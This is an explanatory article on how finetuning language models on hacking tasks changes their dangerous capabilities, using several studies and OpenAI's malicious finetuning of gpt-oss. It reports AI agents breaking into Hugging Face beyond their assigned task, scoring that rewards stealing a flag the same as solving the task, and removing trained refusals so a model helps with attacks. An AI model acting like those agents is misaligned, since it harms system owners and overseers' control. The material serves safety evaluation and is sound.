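# How finetuning on hacking and other narrow tasks changes the dangerous capabilities of language models

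## What does it mean to finetune a model on hacking?

Finetuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers use it to fit a general language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to a particular job, such as answering medical questions or finding security flaws in software. The model before finetuning is called the starting model. Researchers measure the effects of finetuning by running both versions on the same tests.

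Hacking here means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to gain access or control that the owner never meant to give. Much of it is legal. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) describes a complete test as starting with reconnaissance and scanning, then breaking in, widening that access, moving on to other machines and writing a report. Criminals need most of the same skills, so a model that gets better at penetration testing also becomes more useful to them.

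### One exercise, from prompt to reward

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) well across an enormous collection of text and code. That collection normally includes security manuals, published vulnerability reports and hobbyists' accounts of solving hacking puzzles, so the model learns a good deal about hacking before anyone trains it on the subject. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that filtering out such texts would not remove the ability to hack, since many attacks depend on reasoning about how a system works rather than on memorised exploits.

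An invented capture-the-flag (CTF) task shows what finetuning adds. In a CTF, the solver must recover a hidden string of text, called the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Here, a practice server runs a town library's online catalogue. Anyone can search for books, but only staff should be able to open the page that holds the flag, FLAG{quiet-please}. The prompt gives the model the server's address, explains that the server exists for practice and asks for the flag. In a successful attempt, the model might read the public pages, try a few ideas that fail, find a mistake in how the catalogue recognises staff, open the page and submit the flag.

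In supervised finetuning (SFT), the trainers show the model a written record of somebody solving this task or others like it, with every command, every reply from the server and the reasoning in between. They then adjust the parameters to make the solver's steps more probable. They minimise −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the record, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The model learns to imitate the solver, including any bad habits, and the procedure doesn't check whether the model's own commands would work. The number of records can be small. For example, He et al. list a system called Cipher, whose makers finetuned a small model on 300 write-ups from Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking.

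In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the library task itself many times instead of learning from the record. A short program compares each submitted string with the real flag and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. In its simplest form, the method that Pentest-R1 and several other hacking agents in He and colleagues' survey use would subtract this average from each reward, giving each successful attempt 0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training then makes every step of a successful attempt somewhat more probable, including steps that contributed nothing, and every step of a failed attempt somewhat less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of RL therefore needs tasks that the model can already solve sometimes.

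The result of the automatic check also doesn't depend on how the model got the flag. A model that broke into the scoring computer and copied the answer would get the same score of 1 as a model that solved the exercise. This is a practical worry, because in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in the training of its next security model, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). The aim was to make the model follow instructions about which systems it may access, so training on hacking can change a model's conduct as well as its skill.

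Both SFT and RL can change every parameter of a model, but training low-rank adapters (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources. The trainer freezes the original parameters and learns only a correction to some of the model's large matrices, with each correction written as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of width 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

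### The harness and the score

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page on its own. With PentestGPT, an early system that He and colleagues discuss, a human operator had to run each suggested command and paste the result back. A harness is software that does this work in the operator's place. It makes the model an agent by giving it tools, instructions and turns. It runs each command, returns the output, stores notes from earlier steps and stops the attempt when time or turns run out.

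Those limits affect the score. For example, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares OpenAI's security model GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was made from. One test requires a full exploit of a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and normally allows 300 turns. Sol did better under that limit, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

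Evaluators usually report pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. An evaluator who runs the library task twenty times and gets the flag five times would estimate pass@1 for that task at 25%, then average over all the tasks in the test. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is important for judging whether a model already had an ability before training. But the evaluator decides what counts as one attempt. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026), Popa and Flynn label a Google security model's result pass@1, although the harness, CodeMender, could call the model up to five times before submitting a single final report. That label is reasonable for the agent as a whole but generous as a measure of the model. The rival scores on the same chart come from the rivals' own reports.

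It is safer to speak of a model's effective capability, meaning what it achieves in practice with given training, prompts, tools and number of attempts. A model has no single effective capability, because a student with a free afternoon and a criminal group with a large computing budget will get different results from the same parameters. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any method of getting a model to perform as well as it can, including finetuning, better prompts and better tools.

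### Why a score can be low

If the model scores close to zero on the library task, it may lack the skill, and would then keep failing however often the evaluator repeated the test. It may have the skill but use it unreliably, finding the mistake in the catalogue once in twenty attempts and misreading the server's replies or running out of turns in the rest. Or it may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look like an attack.

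Finetuning can raise the score in each case, and the score alone is not enough to tell the cases apart. The difference matters for safety. If the starting model lacked the skill, the training created a danger. If the model was unreliable, the danger already existed, because anyone willing to keep trying could get it to succeed. If the model refused, it already had the ability, and the developer's safeguard was holding it back.

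Refusals are the easiest of these to isolate. OpenAI tested how often models go along with requests for advanced hacking help. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Switching off the separate filters that screen requests before they reach the model raised this only to 2.0%, so nearly all the resistance came from refusals trained into the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. These figures measure willingness and are very little evidence of skill, since OpenAI describes Sol, which completed almost none of the requests, as state of the art on cybersecurity tasks.

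Most comparisons are harder to interpret, because developers tend to change a model's refusals and its skills at the same time. OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of its 2026 security models, as a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). With GPT-5.6-Cyber, it set out both to reduce refusals and to improve specialised skills. A higher score after such training could come from either change. One remedy is to compare the finetuned model with its starting model only on requests that the starting model accepts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI made a comparison of this sort for its newest security model. The remedy is imperfect, because the requests that a cautious model accepts may be milder than those it refuses. Sometimes refusals prevent a comparison altogether. Popa and Flynn left newer models from Anthropic and other rivals out of one test on Chrome's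 code because those models refused the tasks.

It is harder to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but uses it unreliably. A model that fails twenty times in a row might still succeed on the twenty-first, and an evaluator can only run a limited number of attempts.

### Finetuning and tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give substantial help towards serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI ties its tests to its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules with levels named High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model reaches Critical for hacking if it can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks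 that use them, without human direction and "with the right tools and access". The last condition makes this a threshold for effective capability. Outside laboratories also run tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes testing the model on three collections of tasks, including 226 challenges that use real systems and range from easier to harder.

In such a test, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. When OpenAI assessed a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", which concerns the most the model might do. To rule out a capability, an evaluator has to try seriously to elicit it, including with the training an attacker might use.

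This is a realistic threat for open-weight models, whose parameters are published. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can finetune the model, and the developer can't monitor them or take the files back. Zhuo and colleagues point out that finetuning weakens trained refusals at low cost, and that an attacker who runs a model privately avoids any filters on the developer's servers. Outsiders already finetune published models on hacking for legitimate research. For example, He and colleagues list xOffense, a penetration-testing system whose makers used LoRA to finetune a published model with 32 billion parameters. OpenAI tried to make its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, dangerous in order to learn what others could do with it.

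A low pass@1 also doesn't show that a model is harmless. Zhuo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants money and does not care which of thousands of targets it comes from. If each attempt costs almost nothing, that attacker can profit from a model that usually fails.

Developers also make specialised security models on purpose. In late 2026, OpenAI offers approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra released on November 5. Google offers governments and other trusted defenders Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). Microsoft has also announced a security model, iTnews reports in *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding and cyber security*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives vetted users access to abilities that its public models may block, and that Google now does much the same with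 its larger general model, Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Cyber's training concentrates on finding flaws and developing exploits, whereas Google put repairing flaws ahead of exploiting them.

Zhuo and colleagues support building such models because they expect attackers to have them anyway and think defenders need to anticipate the attacks. They would keep the attacking agents inside closed, audited practice networks and pass only the lessons on to defensive agents. The companies go further and let approved customers use the models in their own security work. OpenAI accepts that reducing a model's safeguards adds risks from both misuse and the model's own behaviour, and it relies on identity checks and monitoring to contain them. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that such controls are enough, because restricted models can leak and others can build equivalents.

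The danger finetuning adds depends first on how much the model improves under the same harness and limits. It also depends on the source of the gain, since new skill, more reliable use of existing skill and fewer refusals call for different responses. A third factor is how far the effects spread, because training on hacking might also improve planning, cooperation with other agents or work in a distant field, and it might damage some of these. Google credits cybersecurity training with part of the improvement in coding and reasoning in Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, but it made other changes at the same time and does not separate their effects. All of this is hard to measure, partly because the same exercises are used for training and testing, as in the library task. He and colleagues warn that a score recording only success or failure cannot distinguish real ability from adaptation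 to the test.

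## How much better does a model get at hacking when trained on it?

Gains in published experiments range from a few percentage points to more than fifty. They are largest when the practice tasks closely resemble the test. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, for example, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) at TU Wien trained Qwen3 4B on one stage of an attack and named the result PrivEsc-LLM 4B. Qwen3 4B is an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

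The stage is privilege escalation, which on a Linux computer means moving from an ordinary user's account to root, the account with full control of the machine. Someone who breaks in often controls only an ordinary account at first. Escalation usually works because an administrator made a mistake, such as leaving a password in a readable file. Success is easy to check automatically. Each machine in the study held a random secret in a file belonging to root, and the harness used that secret to confirm that the model had root's powers.

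### Practice machines without the test's answers

The test was an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios, which two professional penetration testers had judged representative. A model trained on the same scenarios might have scored well just by remembering them, so Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators that produce practice machines, each with its own family of mistake. The generators randomize details such as user names, passwords and file locations. The team removed the benchmark's programs, passwords and file paths from the generators, then searched every training record for them and found no matches.

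Ten of the 12 scenarios belong to families that the model practised, though the details always differed. Another has no direct counterpart among the generators, but the starting model could already solve it. The last scenario involves the container software Docker, and the team kept its family out of training.

Training began with SFT on solutions from a teacher, the much larger open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The team kept 2,000 records of the teacher solving practice machines, 200 from each generator, and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter to imitate them. This stage also made the model succeed often enough for RL to work.

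In the RL stage, the model made eight attempts at each practice machine. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it reached root and −1 if it failed. A quick success could earn up to 0.1 more, and an attempt lost 0.05 if it contained a command that the harness couldn't interpret. Even a slow success with such a command therefore scored at least 0.95, far above any failure.

### From 41% to 93%

Normann and colleagues ran each model ten times on each scenario, for 120 runs per model, and measured how often it gained root access within 20 rounds. A round is one call to the model plus the execution of any commands it issues. The starting model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. SFT raised this to 79.2%, and RL raised it further to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model from Anthropic, succeeded in every run.

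Imitating the teacher thus produced almost three quarters of the gain. RL mostly helped on scenarios that the model could solve but often didn't finish. On one multi-step scenario, for example, the model succeeded in only four of ten runs after SFT, because it tended to run out of rounds, but in all ten after RL.

With a limit of five rounds, the small model beat Claude, 78.3% to 66.7%. It had learned to get a lot done early. In one successful run, it issued nine checks in its first round and reached root in its fourth. This helps when time is short, but it comes from familiarity with this kind of task and is little evidence of general ability.

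Without the training, Qwen3 14B, a bigger model from the same series, did not match the trained model, reaching 51.7% at best. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model nearly eight times the size of the trained one, reached 80.8%. The limit on rounds also strongly affects such comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 52.5% within 20 rounds but 92.5% within 60, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 would have badly underestimated it.

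The training took about 53 hours of GPU time and cost $121. That figure excludes the teacher's records, the search for good settings and experiments with other designs, so a team starting from scratch would pay more. Counting failed attempts, each successful escalation then cost about 0.2 cents with the trained model, against 17.6 cents with Claude, so the savings cover the $121 after roughly 700 successes.

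The saving is much smaller when the small model is compared with its teacher, which succeeded in 99.2% of runs at about half a cent per success. At that price, recovering the $121 would take around 47,000 successes. The better reason to train a small model is that it can run privately, which lets penetration testers keep clients' data on site and lets criminals avoid a provider's monitoring.

### Why a teacher without the answers taught best

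Normann and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, to find out which parts of the method mattered. They first compared records from a teacher given a hidden solution to each machine, which they deleted before training the student, with records from a teacher given only what the student would see. They also varied how much of the teacher's written reasoning they kept. They then tested each student 500 times on practice machines reserved for these tests, again with a limit of 20 rounds.

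| Reasoning kept in the records | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short summary | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best student model learned from a teacher that had to solve the problem without being given the solution. A teacher that has the solution tends to go straight to the right place, and may do so without any visible clue on the machine, so a student can copy its steps without learning how to choose them. The unaided teacher explores, fails and recovers, which its student also needs to do. The unaided teacher's records were also much longer, averaging about 8,750 tokens with full reasoning, compared with 3,500 for the teacher that had the solution.

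This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The team switched on extended thinking only when the teacher didn't have the solution, so some of the 8-point gap in the bottom row could reflect better reasoning in the records rather than the absence of hints. With short summaries, the teacher that saw the solution did slightly better. Full reasoning helped in both versions, and that result is firmer.

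### Why more RL made the model worse

The second ablation compared four reward formulas over 1,000 steps of RL. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model 100 times on the reserved practice machines. With all four formulas, the success rate rose from 76% after SFT to between 87% and 90% within the first 400 steps. It then declined on the reserved machines but stayed high on the training machines.

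This is overfitting, or learning the quirks of the training examples at the expense of the general skill. The generators could vary a machine's details only within fixed lists. One family, for instance, used 24 programs in training and three others on the reserved machines. A model that practises long enough can learn to try familiar answers before examining the machine.

The worst decline, from 90% to 75%, came with a formula that gave a bonus for using fewer rounds. The bonus encouraged guessing, and the model often tried a familiar attack in its first round, before it had any evidence that it would work. The decline was only from 90% to 87% with the formula the team finally chose, which measured elapsed time instead. Each test had 100 runs, so the 3-point drop could easily be chance, though the 15-point drop is less likely to be.

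The team used the version from step 300 as its final model. Someone who watched only the training score would have kept training and ended up with a model that was worse at hacking. When evaluators finetune a model to find out how dangerous it could become, training it for longer doesn't guarantee a better estimate of its peak ability.

### A trained model needs less careful prompting

After the main experiment, Normann and colleagues repeated the benchmark with three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The first was the detailed prompt from the main experiment. The second added a request for efficiency and a short checklist. The third was minimal and gave only the task, the conditions of access and the definition of success. Each model made 240 new runs with each prompt.

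The starting model's success rate fell from 42.1% with the detailed prompt to 25.4% with the second and 21.7% with the minimal one. After finetuning, the success rate barely depended on the wording: PrivEsc-LLM 4B scored 90.0%, 91.7% and 88.3% with the same three prompts.

The measured benefit of training therefore depends on how well the evaluator prompts the starting model: it is 48 points with the detailed prompt and 67 with the minimal one. An evaluator who used only the minimal prompt would miss about half of what the starting model could do and would wrongly attribute the difference to training. Even with the best of the three prompts, the starting model scored far below the trained one, so good instructions could not have replaced the training here.

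For misuse, the trained model's reliability across system prompts may be as important as its higher score. Someone who doesn't know how to instruct a hacking agent would get good results from the trained model but poor ones from the starting model. However, the test changed only the system prompt and kept the tools and the rest of the harness the same as in training. The model might be much less reliable in an unfamiliar harness.

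### The family it had not practised

PrivEsc-LLM 4B succeeded in all ten runs on every scenario from a family it had trained on. On the Docker scenario, it succeeded in two of ten runs within 20 rounds, and the other eight were its only failures on the benchmark. With 60 rounds, it succeeded in three. The model found the weakness every time and usually gained root privileges inside a container, a sealed-off compartment on the machine. But it seldom went on to gain control of the machine itself, and it used up its remaining rounds repeating steps that had already failed.

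Normann and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 4B learned too little about Docker in pretraining. Their practice machines taught it nothing about Docker, and they cite earlier research in which RL mostly strengthened behaviour that a model already had. Gemma 4 31B's results support this explanation, since it solved the Docker scenario in all ten runs without any of their training, as did Claude. But Gemma and Qwen3 4B differ in developer, training data and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

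Ten runs on one scenario are also weak evidence, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. And with only one held-out family, we can't tell whether Docker is typical of unpractised families or unusually hard for this model. But the result does rule out the idea that practice on ten families made the model good at privilege escalation in general.

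In a survey of penetration-testing systems, He and colleagues similarly found that specialised systems improved mainly on narrow classes of task. Many of those systems improved because of special tools or stored knowledge, so this limitation isn't unique to finetuning.

Every machine in the benchmark behind the 93.3% had a weakness, so a model that always assumed there was one would never be wrong. A useful agent would also have to recognise when it had found nothing on a properly secured machine and stop, but the study didn't measure that.

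### More varied practice, smaller gains

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues built CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 CTF challenges for training hacking agents, from a public archive at Arizona State University (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). Setting up an old challenge by hand can take an expert an hour because it needs the right versions of its software, so the team had a language model write the set-up files. Of the 658 challenges, 650 worked consistently. The team removed three that also appeared in their tests.

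Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges and solved 274 of them. The team removed duplicates, limited the number of records per challenge, and used the remaining 486 successful records for SFT on three sizes of Qwen3. The team tested the models on three collections of CTFs, written for high-school, university and professional competitions. The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

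| Starting model | High school (91 tasks) | University (192 tasks) | Professional (40 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

The biggest model gained 9.9 points overall, compared with 38 points from SFT alone in Vienna. Its score on the university tasks more than doubled, but it still failed nine times out of ten. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. In Vienna, ten of the 12 scenarios came from families the model had practised, whereas CTF challenges range from code-breaking to analysing damaged files and often have little in common. The studies also used different models and harnesses, and CTF-Dojo had only a quarter as many records,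 so the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

More records might have helped, since the 32B model's score rose almost in a straight line as Zhuo and colleagues increased the number from zero to 486. But the same starting model scored only slightly higher, 33.4%, when trained on a different set of 9,464 records from the Cyber-Zero project, so the gains from adding data of that kind may soon shrink.

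The trained 32B model narrowly outscored both of its teachers, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. The teachers made six attempts at each challenge, and the records kept only their successes. For some challenges they also had hints from people's published solutions, and the team later removed those hints from the records. The student could outscore them because it learned from their best work and could reproduce some of it in a single attempt.

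The Vienna study later found hints of this sort unhelpful, but the two results don't really conflict. Zhuo and colleagues showed that hints let models solve more challenges, which yields more records. For example, Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the collection rose from 23.9% to 32.5% with hints. Their experiment didn't compare student models trained on records made with hints to those trained on records made without them.

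Another concern, raised in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), is that some records may show shortcuts or lucky guesses, because a correct flag was the only evidence of a good solution.

In a study of defensive work, larger models did not always gain more from training, though the CTF-Dojo results might suggest that they would. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted 1,034 security flaws in real software and trained three sizes of Gemma 4 on records of successful repairs. On a test in the programming languages of the training data, the largest model improved from 58.0% to 72.7% and the middle one, with 12 billion parameters, from 8.7% to 16.7%. On repairs in other languages, the middle model gained more, rising from 3.9% to 12.8% while the largest rose from 12.2% to 14.8%.

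### Training an adviser instead of the hacker

Finetuning normally requires access to a model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) gets around this by training an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to write short plans for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 to carry out, without changing those three models.

The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software. The agent receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Du and colleagues used 260 tasks for training and 200 others for testing. They trained the planner with SFT on earlier attempts, then with RL. During RL, the planner wrote 16 plans for each task, and an executor tried them all. Plans earned partial rewards for intermediate progress and the largest reward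 for full success.

In the tests, the planner and executor had up to eight attempts at each task. They kept notes on what had failed and stopped once the checker confirmed a success. Du and colleagues compared this setup with three others, none of which had a trained planner.

| Executor | Eight separate attempts | Notes, no planner | Notes, untrained planner | Notes, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
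| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Training improved the planner's results by 12 to 15 points. But all three executors did better using their own notes alone than with the untrained planner, and the trained planner beat those notes by only 4 to 7.5 points. The larger gain measures how much training improved the planner, while the smaller one is closer to what an attacker would gain by training a planner. None of these scores is a pass@1, because every arrangement allowed up to eight attempts at a task. In the three arrangements with notes, the agent could also learn from the checker between attempts.

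The planner trained only on attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, yet it also helped the other two executors. So a developer who controls a model's parameters doesn't fully control how well the model can hack, because someone else can train a planner to advise it. The model's refusals would still be an obstacle.

All of this relies on the automatic checker, which makes some mistakes. Du and colleagues found three test tasks on which even the benchmark's official solution failed the check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a large model that was also trained to reproduce real flaws, explains how such errors arise. If the official repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes the program both before and after the repair, and the checker rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. These errors slightly distort test scores, and in RL they also produce wrong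 rewards that the model learns from.

*Pen-Strategist* (Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also trained a planner, but without an automatic check of success. Qwen3-14B was given descriptions of half-finished penetration tests and asked for the next move. The data came from published solutions to 240 practice machines, 200 for training and 40 for testing. During RL, GPT-4o judged how closely each answer matched the recorded one. On machines outside the training set, the average score for strategy rose from 0.39 to 0.73 out of 1.

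Some of this large gain may come from the model learning to write plans that the judge scores highly, because the test used the same judging criteria as the training reward. A better measure is whether the plans lead to solved tasks. Ginige and colleagues used their model as the planner in PentestGPT on 20 CTF challenges, with five runs at each. Training raised the number of successful runs from 5 to 17 out of 100, compared with 13 for GPT-5.

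Ginige and colleagues also report that their model completed 47.5% more subtasks than GPT-5 on six practice machines, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the training improved Qwen3-14B. SFT barely helped their model, whereas it produced most of the gain for the Vienna model. This may be because the Vienna model was trained to imitate whole attempts, including the teacher's reasoning and recoveries from mistakes, while Pen-Strategist's examples each gave one recommended move and a short justification.

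## What did OpenAI find when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with the published files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that developers of open-weight models should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including finetuning.

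In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking, a method they call malicious finetuning. The training raised biology scores substantially but barely changed hacking scores, even though OpenAI had far greater resources than the researchers who taught small models to hack.

### An attacker with millions of dollars

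Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialist training data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can train an existing model much further but can't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. To find out what the most skilled attackers of this kind could achieve, the team used the RL software behind OpenAI's own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have tools as good, so in this respect the test was more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

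The attacker's assumed budget is also large, of the same order as the cost of originally training gpt-oss-120b. That training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

OpenAI gave both versions extra training that brought refusals close to zero and left the model's general abilities intact. It didn't try to maximise AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

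### Biology: web access and expert questions

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues used RL to train the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that web access greatly improves biology scores. The training questions came from public collections, material OpenAI had prepared with specialists, and the data behind Deep Research, its tool for long web investigations. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The team therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

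OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The team also had scores from human experts on four tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
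| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below experts and o3 |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the finetuned model beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool, so only a smaller part can have come from better biological skill. They also made training data for the model's specific weakness on ProtocolQA, but the finetuned model still fell short of the experts there.

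SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the finetuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI hadn't finetuned the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. Two more rivals, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with its finetuned model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological risk from models anyone could already download.

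Taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't raise the biology scores. OpenAI also found little sign that its choice of pretraining data had limited the model. It had roughly halved the share of several biology collections in that data, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing half. But OpenAI had also filtered out the most hazardous documents entirely, and Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring those might help.

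### Hacking: 264 exercises and a harder test

The hacking version was trained on 264 CTF challenges from public competitions, in fields such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. They included high-school and university challenges and some the team had not graded by difficulty. The team kept the professional challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. The model therefore had to apply what it had learned to harder problems, whereas PrivEsc-LLM 4B was tested mostly on new versions of mistakes it had trained on.

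The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard security tools and could search the web. Because people publish solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges, the model could have cheated by looking them up. To prevent this, the team had o3 list sites with solutions or source code, then blocked those sites and any page containing the correct flag. The team saw no cheating.

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12 instead of pass@1. Finetuning raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, the finetuned version scored three points below o3.

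OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out several linked steps. It classed four as easy and one as medium. In the medium one, the model had to exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move from machine to machine. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five without hints. These tests could show that the models were far from carrying out a complete attack, but they could not show whether training had helped, because a model that learned to get halfway through would still score zero. (Wallace and colleagues suggest that hints led to some successes, while the model card reports none. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement.)

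The team then tried other ways to raise the CTF score. It used SFT to train gpt-oss on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and also had gpt-oss reword those attempts to be closer to its own writing style. In another experiment, the model proposed several commands at each step and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four points or raised the model to o3's level.

### How many attempts would be enough?

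An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go with the formula

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, k is the number of attempts and α describes how much a new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, they tend to fail for the same reasons, so each additional attempt helps less.

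Suppose that p is 20%. If the attempts were independent, seven would be enough to pass 75%. With α at about 0.31, it would take around 367, which is the number the team estimated gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on the professional challenges. (The 20% is invented, but it shows how strongly the result depends on α.)

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. They fitted the curve to scores they already had, using a formula that assumes the model will eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, reaching 75% could take far more attempts or be impossible. They think hundreds of attempts would be practical for an attacker who searches open-source code on a private machine. On a live system, so many failures would probably attract attention.

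### Why did the hacking score barely move?

The methods that had helped most in biology helped little in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. According to a language model that classified the attempts, the finetuned version didn't try to browse in 74% of them, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

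Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its commands could run, wasted time on slow ones, or gave up too soon and guessed. It also made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on CTFs didn't fix these problems.

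This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. It also needs qualifying, because specialised practice can sometimes improve time management. RL taught PrivEsc-LLM 4B to finish tasks that it had previously run out of time on.

One possible explanation is the difference between the starting models. Qwen3 4B was small and succeeded in well under half of its test runs, so it had room to improve. OpenAI's model was much larger and had already been through RL that teaches a model to persist with a task and use its tools. OpenAI also used a fixed set of exercises that drew on many skills, as CTF-Dojo did, whereas the Vienna team could generate new machines for a single stage of an attack.

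The teachers also differed. The teacher in the Vienna study solved nearly every test scenario, so the student had a lot to learn from it. OpenAI's teacher was a forerunner of o3, and o3 itself scored only a few points higher than gpt-oss on the professional challenges, so imitating that teacher could hardly have produced a gain of 40 points.

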